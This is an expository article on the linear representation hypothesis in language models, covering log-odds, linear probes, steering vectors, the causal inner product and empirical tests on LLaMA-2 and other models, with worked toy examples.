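# The linear representation hypothesis in language models, stated as a change in next-token probabilities

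## How a language model turns a vector into next-token probabilities

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a neural network encodes a concept as a direction in its hidden space, the space of vectors it computes between its input and its output. In a language model, the concept might be the gender of the person a sentence is about, the tense of a verb, or whether the text is in French or English. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks store concepts, states the hypothesis in its usual current form, that high-level concepts are directions in the hidden space.

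If the hypothesis is true, simple arithmetic on those vectors should let us read a concept out of a model or change it. Many methods for interpreting and controlling language models rely on this. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that such methods are often brittle and have usually not competed with fine-tuning (training the model further). They suspect that researchers do not yet understand the linear structure well enough. Any exact version of the hypothesis has to start from the last step of the model's computation, which turns a vector into next-token probabilities.

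### From text to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. LLaMA-2, which several studies of the hypothesis use, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

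The model first replaces each token of the text with a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the previous ones. The final layer's vector for the last token is the context embedding, written λ. The model predicts the next token from λ alone, so two texts with the same λ get the same predictions.

The model also holds one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). While λ changes with the text, the unembedding vectors stay as training left them. The dot product λ·γ(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, is the logit of token y. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax rule turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

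P(y | x) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ·γ(y′))

Here x is the text so far, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every token, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) shortens the rule to P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y)), where ∝ means "proportional to". The logarithm of the denominator is the log-normaliser, A(λ), so the log-probability of a token is λ·γ(y) − A(λ).

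### Log-odds are linear in λ, probabilities are not

The log-odds of two tokens a and b are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Two lines of algebra give them:

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = (λ·γ(a) − A(λ)) − (λ·γ(b) − A(λ))

= λ·(γ(a) − γ(b))

The log-normaliser A(λ) cancels in the log-odds, leaving the dot product of λ and a fixed vector, so the log-odds are linear in λ. Each individual probability still contains A(λ), which is not linear and depends on every token in the vocabulary.

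A toy model shows the difference. Suppose the text is "He is my" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "father", "mother" and "friend". Each token's vector has two numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic: γ(father) = (−1, 1), γ(mother) = (1, 1) and γ(friend) = (0, −1). The context embedding starts at λ = (−1, 0), and each step adds (1, 0) to it.

| Steps | λ | Log-odds, "mother" against "father" | P(father) | P(mother) | P(friend) |
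|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 |

Each step raises the log-odds by 2, but the probability of "mother" rises by 0.243, then 0.332, then 0.202. The probability of "friend" rises and then falls even though its logit is 0 in every row, because the other two logits change the softmax denominator.

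Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the softmax formula applies only to the vector directly before the unembedding step. A vector from a middle layer still has to pass through the remaining layers, so the two lines of algebra above don't guarantee that the log-odds are linear in that vector.

### Concepts, probes, steering vectors and KL divergence

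Park and colleagues informally define a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation. Formally, it is a hidden variable that the context influences and that influences the output. They consider only concepts with two values, and they order the values, as in male⇒female, so that the sign of a direction has a meaning. They specify each concept with a set of counterfactual pairs. For gender, these include "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", which differ only in gender. This method assumes that the token alone determines the concept's value, as "king" implies male but a neutral token such as "friend" implies neither gender.

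A linear probe is a linear function that estimates a concept's value from a model's vectors. It is commonly a logistic regression, P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b), where W is the concept, λ is the model's vector, the vector β and the number b are fitted to labelled examples, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts log-odds into a probability. To build a probe that distinguishes French from Spanish, a researcher would run passages in both languages through the model, record the vectors, and fit β and b to predict each passage's language.

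A steering vector is a vector v that a researcher adds to a model's internal vector λ to change its output, replacing λ with λ + tv for some strength t. Park and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 the text "Long live the" and added a male⇒female vector. Without steering, the most likely next token was "king". It was the capitalised "Queen" at strength 0.1 and "queen" from 0.2 onwards. By 0.4, "king" was no longer among the five most likely tokens.

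KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The order matters. Between the first and last rows of the table above, the divergence is 2.46 nats with the first row as P and 1.82 nats with the last row as P. The measure becomes large when Q gives little probability to a token that P makes likely. In the first order that token is "father", which falls from 0.665 to 0.016. For two softmax distributions with context embeddings λ and λ′, Park and colleagues write the same quantity through the log-normaliser:

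D(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − E[γ | λ]·(λ′ − λ)

The term E[γ | λ] is the average of the unembedding vectors γ(y), weighted by each token's probability under λ. It is also the gradient of the log-normaliser A at λ. If A were linear, the right-hand side would be zero, so the divergence measures how much A bends between the two points.

### From word arithmetic to a named hypothesis

The idea is older than large language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that a relation between words corresponded to a roughly constant offset between the vectors a neural language model had learned for them. Subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "Queen". They used these offsets to correctly answer almost 40% of a set of questions about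 grammatical forms.

In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced a much larger test, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. To find the word that is to "small" as "biggest" is to "big", they computed biggest − big + small and looked for the word vector at the smallest angle to the result, excluding the three question words. In a comparison of four architectures on the same data, the skip-gram architecture correctly answered 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the syntactic ones.

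Accuracy depended heavily on excluding the question words from the possible answers. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) allowed these words as answers, and the original method's accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The search most often returned the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) had already described a baseline that ignores the first pair of words and returns the nearest neighbour of the third. This baseline is likely to answer correctly when the offset is small and the right answer is that neighbour. Results also varied with the test set. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

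These findings weaken the test more than the idea of a shared direction. The offsets for many word pairs could all point the same way and still be too short to move the sum far from "king". But the findings do make a correct answer to the famous question weak evidence of a shared direction, and comparing the offsets with one another is a better check.

The present wording comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study of very small networks. They describe networks as representing "features of the input" as "directions in activation space", where activation space is the space of the network's internal vectors. If two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the network's vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Only this last step is linear. They think the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input,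 since it may take many layers of computation to establish, for example, that a text is about a woman. They expect features to be represented as directions because a typical layer starts with a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it lies along a direction, but not otherwise. They also note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, a caveat that has since proved important.

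The term spread quickly after that. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers that use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" and found 16 by the end of 2023, 165 by the end of 2024 and 612 by December 2025. Three of these are older papers on unrelated subjects. The count measures the popularity of the phrase, and much of the literature does not test the hypothesis. A substantial share of the papers in the survey assume it to justify linear tools such as probes and steering vectors.

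### Three readings of "linearly represented"

With so many users, the phrase has come to cover several claims. Park and colleagues separate three of them.

On the subspace reading, a concept such as gender is represented by a line, and the differences between the words in each counterfactual pair all lie along it. For example, the vector from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". The word arithmetic of 2013 is based on this reading.

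Under the measurement interpretation, a linear probe can recover the concept. For example, the log-odds that the output will be French are a linear function of the model's vector for the text, and that function is the representation of English⇒French.

In the intervention reading, the representation of a concept is a steering vector that, when added, changes the value of that concept and leaves other concepts unchanged. For example, adding the vector for English to French switches the language of the output without also changing a man to a woman.

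These three claims are not obviously the same. The first concerns differences between word vectors, whereas the other two concern the vector of a whole text, and in a language model λ and γ(y) belong to different spaces. The log-odds formula links them in one way. If γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man) are parallel, a single direction measures the log-odds of both pairs. But a probe fitted to ordinary text may not find that direction. Park and colleagues give the example of French text that is disproportionately about men, where a probe for French could also pick up gender because gender helps predict the language. Lee and colleagues argue that the 2024 formalisation does not cover the usual practice, because it takes the measuring direction from word pairs, while a standard probe learns both its direction and its threshold from labelled examples.

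A good probe also doesn't determine which vector to add. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) to the starting λ raises the log-odds of "mother" against "father" from −2 to 0. Adding (1, 1) has the same effect on those log-odds, so a probe for gender would give the same output for both. But the probability of "friend" is 0.333 after the first addition and 0.063 after the second, because (1, 1) also moves λ along the coordinate that separates family members from friends. Infinitely many vectors produce the same shift in gender, and the intervention reading needs one that changes nothing else. Park and colleagues proved that the three readings are connected, but only at the final layer and only after defining "nothing else" precisely.

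## The view that a concept is the direction that shifts its own log-odds and no others

Park and colleagues define "nothing else" in terms of words rather than anything inside the model. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a short talk on the work, Veitch (2023) explains that concepts "don't need to have an ontological status for the model". They are differences that people can put into words and that change the output coherently. He adds that he soon stopped asking whether the hypothesis was true and asked instead what it meant. The work produced definitions and theorems about the final layer, most of which need only a few lines of algebra.

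### Concepts that can vary freely of each other

For a concept W, let Y(0) and Y(1) be the two tokens of a counterfactual pair, such as "king" and "queen". With a second concept Z, let Y(w, z) be the token for which W has value w and Z has value z. W and Z are causally separable if Y(w, z) is well-defined for all four combinations of values. Gender and language are causally separable in English and French, where the four tokens are "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable, because no word is both French and Russian.

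Separability depends on which words exist, not on how often they occur together. Even if nearly all French text were about men, "reine" would still be a French word for a woman, so gender and language would still be separable.

Taken strictly, the definition also excludes some pairs of concepts that seem unrelated, such as gender and past tense. No English word can vary in both, since "king" has no past tense and "accepted" has no gender. This exclusion matters because the main theorems assume thousands of separable concepts.

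Another weakness of word pairs is that one pair can illustrate several concepts, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. Park and colleagues use "bad" and "terrible" as a pair for frequent⇒infrequent, but the two words also differ in strength. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the pairs don't all share the same unwanted difference.

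### The direction between words acts as a probe

The first definition concerns the unembedding vectors. A concept W has an unembedding representation γ_W if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ_W, with α > 0

α may differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive so that every pair points the same way. If γ_W exists, it is unique up to a positive factor.

The measurement theorem follows at once. If we know that the next token is one of the two in a pair, substituting the definition into the log-odds formula gives

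log-odds of Y(1) against Y(0) = α λ·γ_W

So γ_W works as the weight vector of a linear probe. The slope α may be larger for "king" and "queen" than for "roi" and "reine", but the direction is the same for every pair.

A probe fitted to text can differ from γ_W. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to equal numbers of French and English passages, where 80% of the French passages and 20% of the English ones are about men, and the rest are about women. Suppose also that the vectors reveal the person's gender, and that within each language gender is unrelated to the other evidence about language. Then the best predictor adds log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds of French when the passage is about a man, and subtracts 1.39 when it is about a woman. This is correct for predicting the language of passages in that collection, but if the researcher adds the probe's weights to λ to get French output, the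 gender component can also move the output towards men.

The words "king" and "roi" are both male, so the difference between them contains no information about gender. For this reason, Park and colleagues suggest that the unembedding representation might be viewed as an ideal probe. It is ideal for isolating a concept, though a probe fitted to a particular collection of text would better predict the language of text in that collection.

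### The direction between contexts acts as a steering vector

The second definition concerns the context embedding λ. Here the pairs are pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". A concept W has an embedding representation λ_W if λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W for all context embeddings λ₀ and λ₁ that meet two conditions:

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

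P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀), for every Z causally separable from W

The first condition requires that the move from λ₀ to λ₁ make the target concept more likely. Dividing both sides of the second condition by the right-hand ratio gives a simpler form, P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀), which Park, Choe and Veitch use in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, a poster on the same work. This means that once we know whether the next token is male or female, the chance that it is French has to be the same for both texts.

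The lemma that connects the two kinds of direction is the centre of the argument:

λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every Z causally separable from W

The proof of the lemma needs only four tokens, such as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". If we know that the token is female, it is "queen" or "reine", so the probability that it is French is the probability that it is "reine". Both conditions in the definition are therefore conditions on the log-odds of a pair of tokens. By the measurement theorem, moving from λ₀ to λ₁ changes the log-odds for gender by a positive multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_W, and the log-odds for language by a positive multiple of (λ₁ − λ₀)·γ_Z. The definition requires the first change to be positive and the second to be zero. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ_W, the lemma follows.

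The intervention theorem then takes one more line. Add cλ_W to λ, and the log-odds for an off-target pair become

α(λ + cλ_W)·γ_Z = α λ·γ_Z + αc λ_W·γ_Z = α λ·γ_Z

which does not depend on c. The same expansion with γ_W in place of γ_Z leaves the term αc λ_W·γ_W, which grows with c. So steering along λ_W raises the target concept's log-odds and keeps those of every separable concept constant.

The theorem fixes the odds within a pair of tokens for a given value of W, but later papers have not always kept that condition. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the requirement, which it calls "causal selectivity", as P(z | λ + αλ_W) = P(z | λ), without conditioning on W. This is a stronger claim than the theorem. Because α differs between pairs, a steering vector can move "king" and "queen" further apart than another gendered pair. It can then shift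 probability from one family of words to another, and if the families differ in how often they are capitalised, the overall probability of a capital changes too. Fixed log-odds also allow a neutral token such as "friend" to gain probability, as Park and colleagues later pointed out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*.

### Why the condition on other concepts is needed

Without the off-target condition, a steering vector v only has to raise the log-odds of "queen" against "king". Adding v changes these log-odds by a positive multiple of v·γ_W, so any v with v·γ_W > 0 works. A vector v in a uniformly random direction would work half of the time, and when it failed, −v would work. A rise in the target's log-odds is therefore very weak evidence that v represents gender.

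The off-target condition v·γ_Z = 0 for a single separable concept Z confines v to a subspace with d − 1 dimensions, where d is the number of components in each vector. With d − 1 separable concepts whose directions are linearly independent of one another and of γ_W, only a line through the origin remains, and v·γ_W > 0 selects one half of it. These conditions therefore determine v except for its length, which is the converse part of the lemma.

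The small version of LLaMA-2 has vectors with 4,096 entries, so the argument needs 4,095 separable concepts for each target, and no one has a list that long. Checking a steering vector against 26 other concepts, even if all 26 are separable from the target, would only narrow the possible vectors to half of a 4,070-dimensional subspace.

Four tokens with two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the effect. Let γ(king) = (0, 0), γ(queen) = (1, 0), γ(King) = (1, 1) and γ(Queen) = (2, 1). The target concept W is gender and the off-target concept Z is capitalisation. The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both lower and upper case, so γ_W = (1, 0). The step from lower to upper case is (1, 1) for both genders, so γ_Z = (1, 1).

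The obvious steering vector is γ_W itself, since no other vector of the same Euclidean length raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" as much. The table compares γ_W with (1, −1), starting from λ = (0, 0), where all four tokens are equally likely.

| Vector added to λ | P(king) | P(queen) | P(King) | P(Queen) | Log-odds, "queen" against "king" | Log-odds, "King" against "king" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
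| none | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.072 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.534 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 1 | 0 |

Both vectors raise the total probability of the two female tokens from 0.5 to 0.731. But (1, 0) raises the total for the two capitalised tokens by the same amount, while (1, −1) leaves it at 0.5. Someone who looked only at gender could not tell these vectors from each other or from (1, 50), which raises the log-odds for gender by 1 and for capitalisation by 51.

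The correct vector satisfies v·(1, 0) > 0 and v·(1, 1) = 0, so it is a positive multiple of (1, −1). In this example, the direction that changes gender is at a 45° angle to γ_W, the direction used to read gender.

### Training does not fix an inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors that determines their lengths and the angle between them, and therefore whether they are parallel or perpendicular. The ordinary dot product is one example. The general form is ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length.

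Park and colleagues show that training a language model cannot single out one of these rules. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and change the model's vectors as follows:

γ′(y) = Aγ(y) + β

λ′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀλ

The new logit is λ′·γ′(y) = λ·γ(y) + λ′·β. The term λ′·β is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and every probability stays the same. The training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions. But the dot product of Aγ_W and Aγ_Z generally differs from that of γ_W and γ_Z.

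In the toy model, let A send (x, y) to (x − y, y). The four tokens move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. Gender is still (1, 0), but capitalisation is now (0, 1), so the angle between them has changed from 45° to 90°. With the matching change to λ, the model's predictions stay the same, and the correct steering vector (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), which is the gender direction itself.

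*All or None* (2024) cites earlier proofs that, under fairly mild conditions, if two models of this type give the same next-token probabilities, an invertible linear map takes one model's representations to the other's. The conditions are that the two models' vectors have the same dimension and vary in enough directions. Statements that remain true under every such map, such as that two word differences are parallel, describe what the model computes. The length of a vector and the cosine of an angle, measured with the ordinary dot product, can change under such a map.

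*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws the stricter conclusion that converting probe weights into a steering vector requires extra structure, such as an inner product. When the coordinates of λ change by a matrix B, a steering vector changes by B, but a probe's weights change by the transpose of B's inverse, because the probe's output has to stay the same. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probe weights into a non-zero steering vector is consistent with every such change of coordinates. Researchers can easily overlook the difference between probe weights and steering vectors because both are stored as lists of d numbers. The paper cites a study that uses probe weights directly as steering vectors and compares the two kinds of vector by cosine. That comparison may be meaningful, but only relative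 to a chosen inner product, which researchers ought to state.

This limits what the ordinary dot product can show, but it can still be useful. The training objective has the same value in each of these coordinate systems, but the starting weights and the training procedure may make some of them more likely than others. Park and colleagues suspect that such effects made the ordinary dot product work tolerably well in LLaMA-2.

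### The causal inner product

Their own choice is an inner product under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular:

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = γ_WᵀMγ_Z = 0 for every causally separable W and Z

They call this a causal inner product. Veitch says that they built in the perpendicularity, and that the ordinary dot product generally lacks it. This property gives a rule for converting one kind of direction into the other. If enough separable concepts exist to form a basis, then λ_W = Mγ_W, up to a positive factor. The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_W is the squared length of γ_W under the causal inner product, so it is positive. The dot product of Mγ_W with γ_Z is ⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C, which is zero. These are the two properties in the lemma, and only one ray has both.

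The conversion is useful because pairs of texts that differ in only one concept are hard to find, while such pairs of words are easy to find. A researcher who knows M can compute a steering vector from word pairs, without needing pairs of texts.

Finding M directly would mean estimating thousands of concept directions. Park and colleagues avoid this by assuming that if W and Z are causally separable, λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ are independent for a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The proof needs only that they be uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French should tell us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the vocabulary and not to running text, where French and male might well be correlated.

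The derivation starts from d mutually separable concepts whose directions form a basis. Scale each direction to length one under the causal inner product and make them the columns of a matrix G. The columns are perpendicular and have length one, so

GᵀMG = I, which gives M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

The steering vectors are the columns of MG. Since their readings of a random token are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of those readings has zeros off the diagonal. Call it D⁻¹:

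GᵀM Cov(γ) MG = D⁻¹

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Substituting M⁻¹ = GGᵀ gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ. If D is the identity matrix, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹, and so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. The resulting formulas are

⟨γ_W, γ_Z⟩_C = γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z

λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_W

The recipe gives the right answer for the four tokens. Their mean is (1, 0.5), their covariance matrix is [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], and its inverse is [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]. Multiplying the inverse by γ_W = (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1). The calculation used only γ_W and the covariance of the four vectors, so it did not need the direction for capitalisation.

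It works because the toy vocabulary is balanced, with one token for each combination of gender and case. Without "Queen", the inverse covariance becomes [[6, −3], [−3, 6]] and γ_W becomes (6, −3). Adding that vector raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 6 and those of "King" against "king" by 3. The only female token left is lower case, so gender and case are correlated and the independence assumption is false. Real vocabularies have such gaps too. LLaMA-2, for example, splits "princess" into two tokens, "prin" and "cess".

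The matrix D is the other weak point. The symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and perpendicularity imposes only d(d − 1)/2 constraints on them, which leaves the d diagonal entries of D undetermined. Park and colleagues set D to the identity and say they have no principle for choosing it. Setting D to the identity amounts to measuring each concept in standard deviations of its own reading across the vocabulary.

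In the toy model, with D as the identity, the steps for gender and capitalisation both have length 2, and the step from "king" to "Queen", which combines them, makes an angle of 45° with gender. Another permitted D doubles the length of the capitalisation step and increases the angle to 63°. The steering vector for gender points along (1, −1) in both cases. The arbitrary choice of D therefore does not change the steering directions for the concepts that make up the basis, but it does affect any claim about how similar two overlapping concepts are.

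### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They used 27 concepts, 22 of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a standard collection of word pairs. The other five were four pairs of languages and frequent⇒infrequent. Because the definitions need single tokens, they had to drop many word pairs, which left 63 for noun⇒plural, 11 for male⇒female and only 4 for pronoun⇒possessive.

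Park and colleagues first tested whether the pairs for a concept share a direction. They estimated γ_W as the average difference over the pairs, then projected each pair's difference onto that average using the causal inner product. Including a pair in the average would inflate its match, so they left out each pair when testing it. For comparison, they projected the differences within 100,000 random pairs of words, and their poster gives "volcano" and "wrote" as an example.

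For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs aligned substantially better with the average than random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", plausibly because a bus also has wheels and windows, so the pair doesn't isolate one factor that could change while the rest stayed the same. But thing⇒colour, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", hardly isolates a single factor any better, and its pairs did align better than random ones. Words for colours differ as a class from words for things, so these pairs could point in a similar direction even with the colours matched to the wrong things. A comparison with random pairs from the whole vocabulary does not rule this out.

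The measurement test used 218 French and 214 Spanish Wikipedia passages of random length, each ending just before a word from a known list of translations, such as "musique" or "música". The theory predicts that λ·γ_W for French⇒Spanish is negative for the French passages and positive for the Spanish ones, and the two histograms separated this way. The male⇒female direction did not separate them. Some separation was expected, because a competent model has to favour Spanish words after Spanish text. The result also shows that a direction averaged from only 35 word pairs captures this preference for text in general, without any fitting to labelled passages.

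To test intervention, they had ChatGPT-4 write texts that should end in "king", such as "Arthur was a legendary", and kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They then added αλ_W to the context embedding, raising α from 0 to 0.4, and plotted the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and of "King" against "king". Adding the male⇒female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" and left those of "King" nearly constant. Adding the lower⇒upper vector raised the log-odds of "King" and left those of "queen" nearly constant, and adding the French⇒Spanish vector didn't change either by much.

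These plots match the theorem, but they are less independent of the first test than they look. At the final layer, adding αλ_W changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by αλ_W·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). This expression doesn't depend on the text, so the shift must be the same for all 15 texts and linear in α. With λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the shift is also α times the projection of the queen–king difference onto γ_W, which the first test measured. The plots add only the finding that the projection of the King–king difference onto the gender direction is small.

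Park and colleagues' check on the independence assumption is also not a separate test of it. Across the 32,000 tokens, they found that the readings λ_W·γ and λ_Z·γ were uncorrelated for gender and English⇒French, but correlated for two verb forms that are not separable. With their formula, the covariance of the two readings equals γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z, which is the causal inner product of the two concepts, so the check repeats an entry in their table of these inner products.

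The most likely next tokens do depend on the text. Besides "Long live the", Park and colleagues list them for two more texts steered from male to female:

| Text | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| "The prince matured and eventually became the" | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | king | king | her | woman | woman |

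The token "em" begins words such as "emperor". Steering brings out the concept here, though not always through the expected word. For the third text, "queen" never ranks first, but at α = 0.4 the top four tokens are "woman", "queen", "female" and "her".

The full ranking for "Long live the" also shows a small departure from the theory. Without steering, the order is "king", "King", "Queen", "queen", so the lower-case form ranks higher for the male word and the capitalised form ranks higher for the female one. If both capitalisation differences were positive multiples of one direction, the same form would rank higher in both pairs. At α = 0.1 "Queen" is still ahead of "queen", but at 0.2 the order reverses, so the gender vector changed the log-odds for capitalisation. The ranking doesn't show the size of that change, which may be slight. Park and colleagues say they expect the definitions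 to hold only approximately.

### Later tests of the same recipe

Results from one model may not hold for others. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, repeated the tests on Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using all 28 pairings of eight European languages and three concepts unrelated to language. Their most detailed results are for Qwen3-4B, where word pairs again pointed towards their concept's average direction more than random pairs did. The two groups separated cleanly for male⇒female, partially for most pairs of languages, and less for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish.

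Their probes for language were less selective. The direction for Italian⇒Portuguese also partly separated French from Spanish text, although it involves neither language. Marinov and colleagues count these two concepts as separable and attribute the overlap to similarity between the languages. Under the 2024 definition, the concepts are probably not separable, because one of the four combinations would require a word to be both French and Italian. If they aren't separable, the theorem doesn't apply to them, and the overlap isn't evidence against it.

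Adding steering vectors shifted the log-odds in the expected direction in all three models. But Marinov and colleagues had only limited success in controlling the text the models went on to generate, and the results depended heavily on the context and on how the tokeniser split words. The intervention theorem covers only a single next token chosen from a given pair, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that it is far from a method for controlling a model's output.

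Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ also helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. They rescaled the vectors with the covariance matrix, as in the causal inner product, and then looked for the rotation that best matched the two languages. As a control, they built fake covariance matrices with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, which stretch and shrink the space by the same amounts as the real one but along directions unrelated to the vocabulary. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real matrix beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and the fake ones did so in 51.0%.

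So the directions in Cov(γ) gave no advantage for this task. This result counts against claims that the causal inner product is the natural geometry for every purpose. It is weaker evidence about steering, because the task did not measure whether other concepts' log-odds stayed constant.

A second finding in the same study fits the theory better. Using the 27 concepts of the LLaMA-2 tests, Acharya and colleagues measured how much of each concept direction lay in the high-variance and low-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. Differences between unembedding vectors, which they examined in four models, lay mostly in high-variance directions. Differences between the final-layer vectors computed for the words leaned towards low-variance directions, and did so more than random vectors in 13 of the 17 models. The formula λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W implies a contrast of this kind, because multiplying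 by the inverse covariance divides each component by its variance and so gives more weight to the directions in which tokens vary least. But many vectors lean towards low-variance directions, so this finding doesn't show that the differences lie along the one exact ray that the steering theorem requires.

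## Extending the definition to concepts that have no natural opposite

Counterfactual pairs work for gender because "king" has a counterpart, "queen". The concept "is an animal" has no such pairs. "Oak" is not an animal, but it differs from "dog" in many other ways, and no word means a dog that is not an animal. Truthfulness is even harder to handle because a sentence can be untrue without any single token making it so. Nguyen and Leng give the example "The earth is flat" in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*.

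For features such as "is an animal", researchers have replaced the pairs with sets of words. For truthfulness, they compare the model's internal vectors for whole texts. Both changes extend the definition to more concepts but treat the off-target condition very differently.

### A feature as a vector with a length

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the set of tokens Y(w) that have an attribute w. For example, Y(mammal) includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". A binary feature is whether the next token belongs to such a set, and a binary contrast, such as mammal⇒bird, compares two sets. This contrast is subordinate to the feature "is an animal" because Y(mammal) and Y(bird) both lie inside Y(animal).

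They work in coordinates that turn the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product. Each token has the vector g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − E[γ]), and the context embedding becomes ℓ = Cov(γ)^(1/2)λ. This change leaves every probability as it was. A vector ℓ_W then represents W if, for every context ℓ and every α > 0,

P(W = 1 | ℓ + αℓ_W) > P(W = 1 | ℓ)

P(Z | ℓ + αℓ_W) = P(Z | ℓ), for every Z that is subordinate to W or causally separable from W

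The new definition adds the word "subordinate". No word is a bird but not an animal, so mammal⇒bird is not causally separable from "is an animal". Under the old condition, a vector for "is an animal" could also make mammals more likely than birds. Concepts with counterfactual pairs have no subordinate concepts, so for them the new definition is equivalent to the old one.

As with word pairs, the second line is about relative probabilities. The probability of a mammal relative to a bird must stay fixed, and the proofs use the condition in this form, comparing two tokens at a time.

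This condition is strong enough to give the vector a length. Take any two animal tokens, such as "cat" and "dog". The contrast between them is subordinate to "is an animal", so adding ℓ_W must not change their log-odds, which means that ℓ_W·g(cat) = ℓ_W·g(dog). The same argument applies to any two tokens outside the set. All animals therefore have one dot product with ℓ_W and all other tokens have a lower one. Moving the origin sets the lower value to zero. If u is the unit vector along ℓ_W, then

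u·g(y) = b if y is in Y(w), and 0 otherwise

Park and colleagues define the feature's vector as ℓ_w = bu. Every token with the attribute projects onto the tip of this vector, and every other token projects onto the origin.

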